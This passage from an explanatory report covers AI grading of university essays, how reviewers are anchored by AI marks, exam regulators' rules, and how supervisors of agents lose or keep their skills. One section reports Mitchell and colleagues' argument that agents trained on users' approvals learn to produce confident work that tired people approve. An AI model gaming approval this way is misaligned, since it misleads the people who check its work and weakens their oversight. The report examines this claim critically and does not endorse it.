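| First | 0 (0.8) | 4 (23.2) | 36 (16) | 40 |
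| Total | 2 | 58 | 40 | 100 |

All the disagreements are by one grade, so Σ(w·O) is 8 + 4 + 4 = 16. In the expected numbers, one-grade gaps add 50 and two-grade gaps add 4 × 4.8 = 19.2, so Σ(w·E) is 69.2. That gives κ = 1 − 16/69.2 = 0.77.

The two graders agree on 84 essays out of 100 and never differ by more than one grade, and their κ of 0.77 would look good in a report. But the AI has passed eight of the ten students who should have failed. Suppose another AI fails the right ten students and makes all 16 of its mistakes between pass and first, eight in each direction. Its κ is 0.80, nearly the same as the first AI's, because so few essays deserve to fail. Anyone who cared about the pass mark would still prefer the second AI. The supervisor has to read the table row by row, starting with the grade where a mistake does the most harm.

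QWK also depends on how spread out the marks are. When Corsi and colleagues combined the three models, the average error was about 5.2 marks at both Cambridge and Nottingham, but QWK was 0.61 at Cambridge and 0.42 at Nottingham, where the human marks were closer together. A QWK from one course therefore can't be used as the minimum acceptable score for a grading system on another.

### How closely current models agree with people

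The table gives the best result that any single model achieved on each measure in the tests by Corsi and colleagues.

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments | 106 | 138 | 364 |
| QWK | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Same degree class as the human mark | 62% | 57% | 37% |
| Average error, in marks out of 100 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 8.3 |

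Human markers agree with each other less than one might expect. Corsi and colleagues cite a 1997 study of UK psychology degrees in which the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units and was lower on optional ones. A 1990 study of blind double marking found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72. By that standard, the best model at Cambridge did about as well as a second human marker might, and the models at the other two universities did slightly worse than the worst human pairs on compulsory units. The comparison is rough because the human figures are decades old and come from other essays. The 761 assignments each had only one agreed human mark, so nobody knows how well a second marker would have done on them.

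Averages hide the pull towards the middle, which all three models shared.

| Mark from human markers | Average difference in the AI mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

UK universities usually fail work below 40. An essay that a person would fail with 38 would get about 50 from the AI if its error were typical for that range. Some of this pattern would appear with any second marker, since an unusually low mark is sometimes just a harsh one. But the AI marks were also less spread out than the human ones, with a standard deviation 46% to 83% as large, which harsh marking can't explain. Telling the models to use more of the scale didn't make any of them more accurate.

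Using several models doesn't help much either. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Their marks agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with human marks least. A department that treats three similar AI marks as triple marking could therefore be falsely reassured.

Agreement in other studies ranges from almost perfect to none. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) compared AI scores with those of two university students on 117 responses to a work-style task, and all the correlations were above 0.9. The rubrics were specific to the task, and each AI score was the average of ten attempts. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found QWK values between −0.04 and 0.02 for student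 essays in higher education, which is no better than chance. One of its criteria was originality, which is hard to write a rubric for.

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) comes closest to the lecturer's setup, because an agent did the marking. On 20 handwritten university exams, the agent gave an average of 0.68 marks more than the human grader (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 1.01). The published statistics imply that on most exams the agent's mark would fall between about 0.7 below and 2.1 above the human's. The paper reverses the direction of this range, which contradicts its own average. The agreement is close, but 20 exams are too few to show how the agent marks unusual answers.

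The agent graded slightly generously, while all three models in the study by Corsi and colleagues graded too harshly on average. A supervisor therefore can't apply a correction from another study to her own students' grades.

### When a teacher sees the AI's mark first

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* requires a human to review every grade before it enters the official record. How well this protects against these errors depends on how much reviewers are affected by anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have already seen.

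There is little direct evidence of how teachers react to AI marks. Comparing AI marks with marks that people gave separately can't show this. *Human or AI?* (2025) comes closer. Teachers scored ten pieces of design work by hand. For ten others, they then chose which of three unlabelled scores they agreed with most: one from an AI, one from teaching assistants and one that combined the two. Because the two tasks used different work, the study can't show whether seeing a score changed what a teacher would have given.

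Results from other tasks suggest the effect could be large. In the experiment with photographs of meals, people who saw a wrong AI suggestion straight away did far worse than people who had no AI. Marking may differ, since teachers know their subject and a mark is a matter of degree.

Suppose the lecturer would give an essay 75 on her own, but she sees that the agent gave it 63 and settles on 69, halfway between them. The student misses a first. On record, she and the agent differ by only six marks instead of 12, so the agent looks twice as accurate as it is. Marks that a teacher gives after seeing the AI's mark are therefore poor evidence of how well the AI grades.

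An experiment could randomly assign teachers to mark without AI, to see the AI's mark first, or to see it only after giving their own. Some of the AI marks would be wrong by a known amount. Timing the teachers would also show how much work the AI saves. If an essay takes 12 minutes to read and three minutes to comment on, the AI can save a teacher at most three minutes unless she reads the essay less carefully.

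### The case for and against AI marking

Speed is the most obvious benefit of automated grading. The Texas Education Agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, according to The Texas Tribune. The agency had just redesigned its tests to include six to seven times as many written answers. A state that has to pay people to read every answer may well go back to multiple choice, which tests less of what students can do.

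Supporters also point to consistency. The e-Assessment Association, which exists to promote technology in assessment, argues in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* that tired human markers are inconsistent and drift from the standard. It describes a project that achieved more than 91% agreement with benchmark marks, but doesn't name the project or say how agreement was measured. When Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, the marks barely changed, but about 1% to 13% of the assignments, depending on the model, did not get the same degree class every time.

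An AI system can also give students more feedback. It can comment on three drafts from each of 200 students, which a lecturer doesn't have time to do. A wrong comment on a practice essay does little harm, because no mark depends on it and the student can ask about it in class.

However, a model's preference for a certain style affects everyone it marks, while a harsh human marker affects only one pile of essays. Students may also learn to write for the model. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, adds in *Using AI in marking* (2026) that exams rest on a kind of social contract, in which students work for years and expect trained people to judge the result. It also objects that AI explanations of a mark may be unreliable or unavailable, so a student would struggle to challenge the mark.

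Better models would weaken some of these objections, but the one about explaining a mark would remain even if the marks were usually right. The evidence for AI feedback on practice work is much stronger than the evidence for AI marks near a grade boundary.

### What exam authorities allow

Ofqual and the Texas Education Agency have reached different answers on AI marking. Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work broke its rules (Ofqual, 2024). This rests on the definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking," quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. In January 2026, Ofqual repeated that marking by AI alone does not comply, but called AI promising for training new markers and checking human marking. It updated its policy paper in July, but the notice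 reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* says the regulatory approach "remains the same".

*More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) previews a speech in which Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, said that AI was already cutting costs and increasing accuracy in the qualifications system, but that it makes mistakes and reflects biases when marking.

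In Texas, the engine scores written answers first. People then score at least 25% of them, and the Texas Education Agency uses those scores to monitor the engine. Up to three-quarters of written answers can therefore be scored by the engine alone. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported in September that this arrangement was still in place. It also reported that corrected test scores had raised the official ratings of nine campuses and five districts. According to the agency, the engine had not graded any of the corrected answers, which were brief entries such as a number or a word.

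The teachers' union Texas AFT is suspicious of the engine. After automation began, roughly eight in ten written answers on one autumn English exam scored zero, compared with about a quarter on the spring exam, which people scored. The agency replied that many autumn candidates are retaking a test they had failed. Both sides could be partly right, since the two exams had different candidates. The fair test is to have a human score the same answers without seeing the engine's scores, then compare the two.

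The two bodies also have different jobs. Ofqual regulates exam boards and doesn't pay for the marking, whereas the Texas agency has to get millions of answers scored on time. Other rules may apply elsewhere, such as the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems in education.

Ofqual's rule depends heavily on the word "sole". *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*, a November 2026 summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, described a dispute over new advice from the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents exam boards. The advice lets teachers use AI to help mark coursework. A critic at a London school objected that teachers had no training for this and could use any chatbot they liked. JCQ answered that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking. But a teacher who glances at an AI mark and accepts it may appear to have followed the rule.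 NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback* is more specific. It requires assessors at the exam board's centres to evaluate the AI's output critically and holds them fully accountable for the marks. Under either requirement, the AI's mark can still anchor the teacher's judgement unless the teacher forms a view of the work first.

### A procedure for the 200 essays

The lecturer should begin by marking 40 randomly chosen essays before seeing any of the agent's marks. A colleague marks 20 of the same essays without seeing her marks, which shows how closely two people agree on this assignment. A random 40 may include only one or two failing essays, so she adds ten essays from last year that have very high or very low marks confirmed by the exam board.

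The agent then marks all 50, and she compares its marks with her own. The average difference shows whether it is too generous or too harsh. If the differences vary by about seven marks, 40 essays give that average only to within about two marks either way. She also makes a table of grades like the one above and reads across the row of failing essays. Then she rereads the essays with the biggest disagreements and decides whose mark was right, which will sometimes be the agent's.

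Next she revises any criterion that the disagreements show to be vague. For example, "shows critical analysis" might become "weighs at least two explanations against the evidence". She should revise the rubric using half of the essays and test the new version on the other half, because otherwise she may only be fitting it to essays she has already read. She should also try only two or three versions. Corsi and colleagues found that the best prompt varied between universities, and suspected that they had too few essays at each one, between 27 and 87, to choose a prompt reliably.

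A constant gap is easy to correct. Adding 3.9 marks to every Claude mark reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7. Spreading the marks out as well, to undo the bunching, raised it to 7.6. If the agent's marks still differ from the lecturer's much more than her colleague's do, she should mark the essays herself and use the agent only to draft feedback.

If the agent does well enough, it marks the other 160 essays in batches, and she re-marks about 30 borderline ones without looking at its marks. She should use the calibration set to decide how wide the borderline range is. The two-mark margin in the earlier sampling example suits an agent with very small errors, and it would miss a failing essay that the agent had given 50. Bunching affects the agent's marks more than its ranking, so she should also re-mark the essays it ranked lowest, even if it passed them all.

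She re-marks another 30 essays chosen at random from the rest, again without seeing the agent's marks. If she finds no serious errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. If she finds several that share a cause, she goes back to the rubric. Then she skims the feedback on the essays she hasn't read, releases the marks herself and tells the students how she used the AI.

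When a student appeals, somebody who hasn't seen the existing mark should read the essay against the rubric. Bauckham told MPs that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). The lecturer can explain a mark she gave herself, but if she has only the agent's paragraph to go on, she should read the essay before defending the mark. Appeals also reveal only some errors. Students who were marked too low may complain, but a student who deserved 38 and got 50 won't. If an appeal succeeds because of a fault in the rubric, she should check every essay the fault could have affected, including those by students who didn't appeal.

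With invented but plausible times, including 15 minutes to mark an essay, the work before any appeals looks like this:

| Step | Hours | Skill it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Mark 40 essays blind, and a colleague marks 20 | 15 | Subject knowledge |
| Compare the marks | 1 | Reading agreement statistics |
| Revise and retest the rubric | 2 | Assessment design |
| Re-mark 60 borderline and random essays | 15 | Subject knowledge |
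| Skim the feedback on the other 100 | 3 | Explaining a mark to a student |

This comes to 36 hours, compared with 50 for marking all 200 essays by hand. The saving is much smaller than the agent's speed suggests, and with only 60 essays the procedure would probably take longer than marking them by hand. She would also have to repeat the calibration whenever the college switched to a new model or she set a different assignment.

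## How the skill to supervise is lost and kept

Thirty of the 36 hours in the lecturer's marking procedure depend on her knowledge of the subject. She gained much of that knowledge by marking essays, the work she now hands to the agent. After twenty years of marking, she may manage without the practice for a while, but a new colleague who starts with an agent may never get it.

### Bainbridge's argument

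In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automating industrial plants and aircraft can erode operators' skills. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than normal running because something unusual has happened, but the operator now gets less practice than when they ran the plant by hand every shift.

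Judgement needs practice as much as dexterity does. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted that the operators monitoring automated plants in her day had usually run them by hand first, so the plants depended on skills that later operators would lack. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

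A supervisor can easily fail to notice that she is getting worse at catching mistakes. The agent that compiled the lecturer's tables was right 80% of the time, but it seemed to her to be right 88% of the time because she caught only 12 of the 20 bad tables in every 100. If her skill slipped and she caught only eight, the agent would seem to be right 92% of the time, and she might well conclude that it had improved. The average time taken by delegating a table for the exam board would actually rise from 279 minutes to 395.

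Poor supervision can have different causes, which need different remedies:

| Cause | Example | How to recognise it | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill never formed | An assistant has only ever reviewed an agent's marks | She marks badly unaided and has never marked well | Doing the work while learning |
| The skill has faded | A lecturer hasn't marked by hand for two years | She marks worse than she used to, even when rested and concentrating | Refresher practice |
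| Attention has dropped | A lecturer accepts the mark for essay 180 without really reading it | She marks well unaided but misses errors in the agent's marks | Breaks, smaller batches and planted errors |

Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, probably because their attention declined. They are very unlikely to have forgotten within one session what a dangerous command looks like.

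### Skill that never forms

Some of the best evidence on learners comes from an experiment with 52 programmers, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). None of them had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant while learning it. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, and the assistant could write a complete, correct solution to both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

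The programmers with AI averaged about half marks on the quiz, and the others about two-thirds. The gap was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15%, though the paper reports it as 17%. Because the assignment was random, access to the assistant probably caused the difference. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask. However, everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

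The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is worrying because a supervisor's main job is to find faults. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirming. They suggest that people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors (typically three, compared with one for people with AI) and had to fix them themselves. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, which the quiz tested.

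The researchers also watched screen recordings and grouped the people with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then let it take over | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
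| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

People who asked for explanations did much better, but they chose to ask, and better programmers may ask better questions. The groups were also tiny. Slowing down doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since people who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as people who pasted it.

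The experiment covered one library and about an hour of work. Participants had little reason to learn, since they earned a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as possible. The assistant was a GPT-4o chatbot. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to be worse for learning because they require even less from the user, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

A second experiment varied how easily people could get help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people worked on puzzles that required them to put six objects in order using five clues. Everyone worked unaided for about eight minutes at the start and again at the end. In the 20 minutes between, one group had no help, and the other two could give up points for hints from a simulated AI that was always right. Each hint revealed the position of one object. Solving a puzzle earned one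 point, and people lost 0.1 points per hint in one group and 0.18 in the other.

People were randomly assigned to these groups, so the comparison between them is causal. In the final round, all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people without hints and 87 for people offered expensive ones. Cheap hints therefore seem to have slowed people without making them less accurate, and expensive hints did no detectable harm. The cheap-hint group also improved less in correct placements per minute than the group without hints, but the evidence for this is weak (a one-sided p-value below 0.10).

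The other findings are only associations. People who bought hints placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute in the final round, compared with 3.86 for people who bought none, but weaker solvers may buy more hints. After allowing for starting ability, Wu and colleagues found that the number of hints didn't predict improvement, but the share of time a person spent working alone before asking for a hint did predict it, though the range around that estimate only just excluded zero. This fits the common advice to try a problem before asking for help, but doesn't prove that it works.

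*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. The data don't record who used AI, so Yao inferred it from more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries.

Some of these users had also reached the finals of elite contests that ban AI. Among those who hadn't, people whose AI-like pattern was one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, compared with an average gain of 300. The finalists showed no clear link. In one of the contests, finalists who had started competing in the AI era tended to be on higher-scoring teams if their practice had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern. Yao interprets this to mean that the qualifying rounds exclude people who let AI do their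 practice for them and admit people who use it to practise better.

Yao acknowledges that none of the Codeforces results is causal. The shift in practice habits doesn't clearly coincide with the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. The difference between finalists and other users is barely significant and depends partly on who stayed active. The contest result is based on 67 AI-era finalists. The study's most useful point for employers may be that people with similar practice records can have very different skills, which only a test without AI will show.

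### Skill that fades

The best-known evidence that AI makes experts worse comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures done without AI in the three months before four Polish centres introduced the software with those done without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

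The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against attributing the decline to AI alone. The study's conclusion, quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, is that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection when AI is not used.

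The study also can't distinguish a decline in skill from reduced attention, because the doctors were using AI for other patients during the same months. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth might search less actively when there is no box, but recover quickly once the software is removed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested how doctors perform after AI is taken away. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm.

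| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly after AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (plausible range 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls outside that range, but a drop from 28% to about 23% would still fit the Norwegian data.

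The trial differed from the Polish study in that it counted polyps instead of adenomas and measured performance after the AI was withdrawn. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. They were also still learning, which could have hidden any loss of skill.

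Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear after doctors stop using AI. Okumura and colleagues found that unaided detection held up over three years of AI use, which an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls "a reassuring signal". But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent, which seems right. The evidence gives some reason to worry about unaided work during periods of AI use, but little reason to think that the damage lasts.

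Autopilots have done much of the flying on airliners for decades, so airline pilots offer an older comparison. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew tended to do worse on these thinking tasks.

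The researchers tested the pilots only once, so they couldn't tell how good the pilots had been before. But if the pattern holds for other work, supervisors of agents have more reason to worry about losing judgement than routine technique. After a year of supervising agents, a programmer may still be able to write a loop but be slower to see why a program gives the wrong answer.

### Whether overseeing agents degrades the overseer

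Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Only some of the evidence for this comes from people who supervise agents.

| Step | Evidence offered | From people supervising agents? |
|---|---|---|
| People who delegate have fewer occasions to look for evidence and weigh alternatives | Research on automation and chatbots | Mostly not |
| Their skills weaken | Studies of other AI tools, including reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model | No |
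| They check agents less carefully | Interviews with developers who use coding agents, and users' own accounts | Yes, but self-reported |
| Companies train agents on users' approvals, so agents learn to produce work that tired people approve | Research on flattering chatbots | No, this is a prediction |

The interviews show that developers take shortcuts, but not that they have become less skilled. They may have skimmed colleagues' code before they had agents, or may skim now because reading every line isn't worth their time. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to measure new supervisors' unaided skill at the start and again after some months, and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues don't report such a study.

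The last step of the argument is the most original. If a company counts approvals as a sign of good work, and users approve confident summaries more readily than detailed ones, training will favour confident summaries. Users then have less to check and approve even more readily, which can happen without anyone intending it. The strength of this loop depends on how much weight approvals get in training, because companies can also train agents on other signals, such as whether code passes hidden tests.

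Mitchell and colleagues also reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that search engine users only have to evaluate a document, whereas agent users have to authorise actions within a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to conclude that it will fail. Experienced users of Claude Code already supervise differently from new ones, although we can't tell from the data whether they do it better.

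Evidence from agent users, including Anthropic's paid testers, therefore supports the claim about attention reasonably well, but the claim about lasting loss of skill still rests mostly on analogy with other technologies.

### Skills that can lapse, and AI that teaches

Some skills aren't worth the effort of keeping. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because an AI query or a web search can correct syntax mistakes. Similarly, the lecturer doesn't need to practise adding up marks if a script checks every total. A skill can probably lapse safely if the supervisor doesn't need it to judge the work and the job can be done another way when the agent is unavailable. Adding up marks meets both conditions, but the lecturer still needs to be able to judge an argument, which meets neither.

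Using AI can leave people better at working without it. Yao cites a study in which call-centre staff handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they got it. Another study he cites found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so players still have to think of their own moves.

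*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) collects experiments in which the effect of AI depended heavily on what it did for the learner. In one, with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students, an ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam taken without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127%. Students who used it did no better on the exam than students who had no AI, but they did not do detectably worse either, so the hints seem to have prevented most of the harm.

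Other experiments found gains. In one with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation, a large effect. But a set of trials with 1,222 people found that AI help harmed later unaided work, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

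Fan doesn't conclude that AI is eroding skills across the population. The large datasets on AI use don't record what people can do without AI, and the experiments that measure this are small and limited to particular settings.

### Ways to keep the skill

**Regular unaided work** is the most direct remedy. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise in a simulator if that wasn't possible. Mitchell and colleagues likewise want supervisors to do the underlying task regularly without AI. This probably works, since people learn and remember by doing, but the studies above don't show how much practice a supervisor needs.

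The lecturer already gets some practice when she checks the agent, because she marks 100 of the 200 essays without seeing its marks. If a better agent let her cut this to 30, she would save 17.5 hours but lose most of that practice. She could make up for some of the loss by including unusual essays, because Bainbridge expected rare and difficult cases to fall to the human.

Employers may find unaided work hard to enforce. In the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Staff with deadlines have an even stronger reason to cheat, so unaided practice needs its own time in the schedule. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend dropping output targets that penalise careful checking.

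**Writing down a prediction before looking at the AI's answer** takes less time than doing a whole task by hand. The meal-photograph experiment tested whether similar designs reduced overreliance, but not whether they preserved skill. The puzzle study offers some indirect evidence that they do, because people who worked longer before asking for a hint improved more.

Thinking hard afterwards may work too. The two programmers who had the assistant write the code first and then questioned it got the best quiz scores, though two people are too few to prove much. Predicting has the advantage of leaving a record. If the lecturer's own marks for essays with known results become less accurate from one year to the next, she has a warning that her skill may be fading, which she couldn't get from watching the agent.

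The **rotation** that Mitchell and colleagues propose can also mean alternating between doing the same job with and without AI. The Polish colonoscopy study is a reason for caution, because its doctors did both kinds of procedure during the same months and still found fewer adenomas in unaided procedures than before AI was introduced. If that decline was real, mixing the two kinds of work didn't protect their skill. Longer unaided periods might, especially with feedback on what the person missed, but no study described here has tried this with people who supervise agents.

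**Keeping entry-level tasks for learning** is meant to help junior staff build skills they would otherwise never develop. They have often learned by doing the simplest part of an expert's job, which is also the easiest part to give to an agent. In an earlier case from surgery that Yao describes, robots let an expert control an operation from a console, so trainees took part less and the approved ways of learning to operate stopped working. Fan cites economists' models of the same problem in offices, along with early evidence that firms adopting AI hire fewer junior workers.

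For the lecturer, this could mean having a new teaching assistant mark 30 essays by hand each term and then discuss the disagreements with her. At 15 minutes an essay, the marking takes seven and a half hours, plus the lecturer's time. The college gives up that time now, while the benefit comes years later and may go to another employer. The programming experiment suggests that working by hand may take less extra time than expected, because access to AI saved beginners no significant time on average. But the four people who had the AI write everything finished in 19.5 minutes, while the group without AI took about 23, so a manager who looked only at speed would favour the people who had learned little.

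Employers can reserve some tasks for juniors to do without AI and still let them use it for others. Yao cites a three-month experiment with patent lawyers in which AI improved the quality of drafts. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than a comparison group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. An employer that looked only at AI-assisted drafts could easily miss which juniors were learning, so it would need to give each of them some unaided work from time to time.

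## Training and testing supervisors

Marking essays by hand maintains the lecturer's judgement, but it doesn't teach her to write a brief for an agent, restrict its access or repair what it has changed. She has to learn those skills separately, and her college needs a way to test them.

### What current frameworks cover

Governments and companies mostly treat this kind of training as part of AI literacy, a loose term for what everybody should know about AI.

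The AILit Framework is for primary and secondary schools. The OECD and the European Commission published a draft in May 2025 and launched the final version on 18 June 2026, after comments from more than 2,000 people, as Rowe reports in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026). The framework lists 19 competences, each at a basic, intermediate and advanced level. Seven are about recognising AI and judging its output and effects. A few others come closer to supervision, such as dividing a problem between people and AI. At the advanced level of the monitoring competence, pupils set checkpoints, compare progress with success criteria and change who does what. The classroom example is a public awareness campaign in which pupils pause to check AI-generated messages. A mistake in a message does no harm until somebody publishes the message.

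The US Department of Labor (2026) issued its framework for workers in February as voluntary guidance. The framework covers five areas: how AI works, what people use it for, how to direct it, how to evaluate its output and how to use it responsibly. The department acknowledges that many jobs will require more, including managing AI systems, but leaves that to later training.

UNESCO published an *AI Competency Framework for Students* and an *AI Competency Framework for Teachers* in 2024. The student framework's 12 competencies cover human agency, ethics, AI techniques and the design of AI systems. The teacher framework adds teaching methods and professional development.

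Anthropic's free AI Fluency course is based on *The AI Fluency Framework* by two professors, Dakan and Feller (2025). Its four competencies are delegation (deciding whether and how to use AI), description (explaining what one wants), discernment (judging the result) and diligence (taking responsibility). The framework covers agents, since one of its three modes of use, called "agency", is setting up an AI system to do future tasks on its own. Anthropic's *AI Fluency* divides delegation into understanding the problem, knowing what different AI systems can do, and sharing out the work. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's Free Masterclass Will Make You an AI Power User*, description and discernment cover the AI's approach and behaviour as well as its output.

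The table compares the four with a supervisor's tasks, using UNESCO's framework for students. "No" means the main outline doesn't include the task, though a teacher might still cover it.

| Task | AILit Framework | Department of Labor | UNESCO | AI Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating | Yes: whether to use AI, and for which steps | Partly: where AI can help | Partly: whether a problem calls for AI | Yes: one of the four competencies |
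| Specifying | Partly: prompts and success criteria | Yes: context, format, data and follow-up prompts | Partly: requirements for systems that students design | Yes: output, approach and behaviour |
| Limiting | No | Partly: which data to keep out of AI tools | Partly: safe use and privacy | No |
| Monitoring | Yes, mainly at the advanced level | No | No | Partly: judging the AI's approach |
| Checking | Yes | Yes | Partly: critical judgement of AI tools | Yes |
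| Recovering | No | No | No | No |

The Department of Labor's framework still mainly teaches people to request information and judge it. Most of the AILit Framework does the same, although its competences on managing AI go further. UNESCO emphasizes understanding and building AI more than supervising it. AI Fluency covers delegation and instruction best, but its outline doesn't include restricting an agent's permissions. None of the four teaches people how to undo what an agent has done, which the lecturer would need to know if 14 students had already received wrong marks.

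Claude Academy's *Building Effective Human Agent Teams*, a newer course still in beta, is about agents that work alongside people. Its lesson titles cover what makes an agent a teammate and how to prepare an organisation, but don't mention stopping an agent or repairing its mistakes. The course ends with a four-minute quiz and a completion badge.

In *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) propose a basic level of AI literacy for everyone, a second for people whose jobs involve AI, and a third for those who operate or oversee high-risk systems. People at the third level would learn to recognise when a system is malfunctioning or gradually getting worse, and when to override it. They would also have to pass an assessment, which the employer would review every year or whenever the system changed. The basic level would require only a record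 of awareness training.

People may already be better at giving instructions than at checking results. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January. About 12% of the conversations produced output such as a document, an app or code. In those, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than in other conversations, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. They may have checked the work outside the conversation, for example by running the code, which Anthropic acknowledges it couldn't observe. But if the pattern is real, a course that spends most of its time on prompts mostly teaches what people already do more readily.

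### Whether training works

There is little evidence that training makes people better at overseeing AI. Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, meets the aims of the EU's legal duty to train staff. One reason they give is that companies train people to be productive, which doesn't teach them to notice misleading output. Another is that researchers designed the validated tests of AI literacy for students and the general public, and checked few of them beyond basic validity. The programmes may still work, but employers can't assume that they do.

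In the classic experiment on training, reported in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Everyone learned that the aid could be wrong, but only some of them experienced its failures during training. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant information people looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

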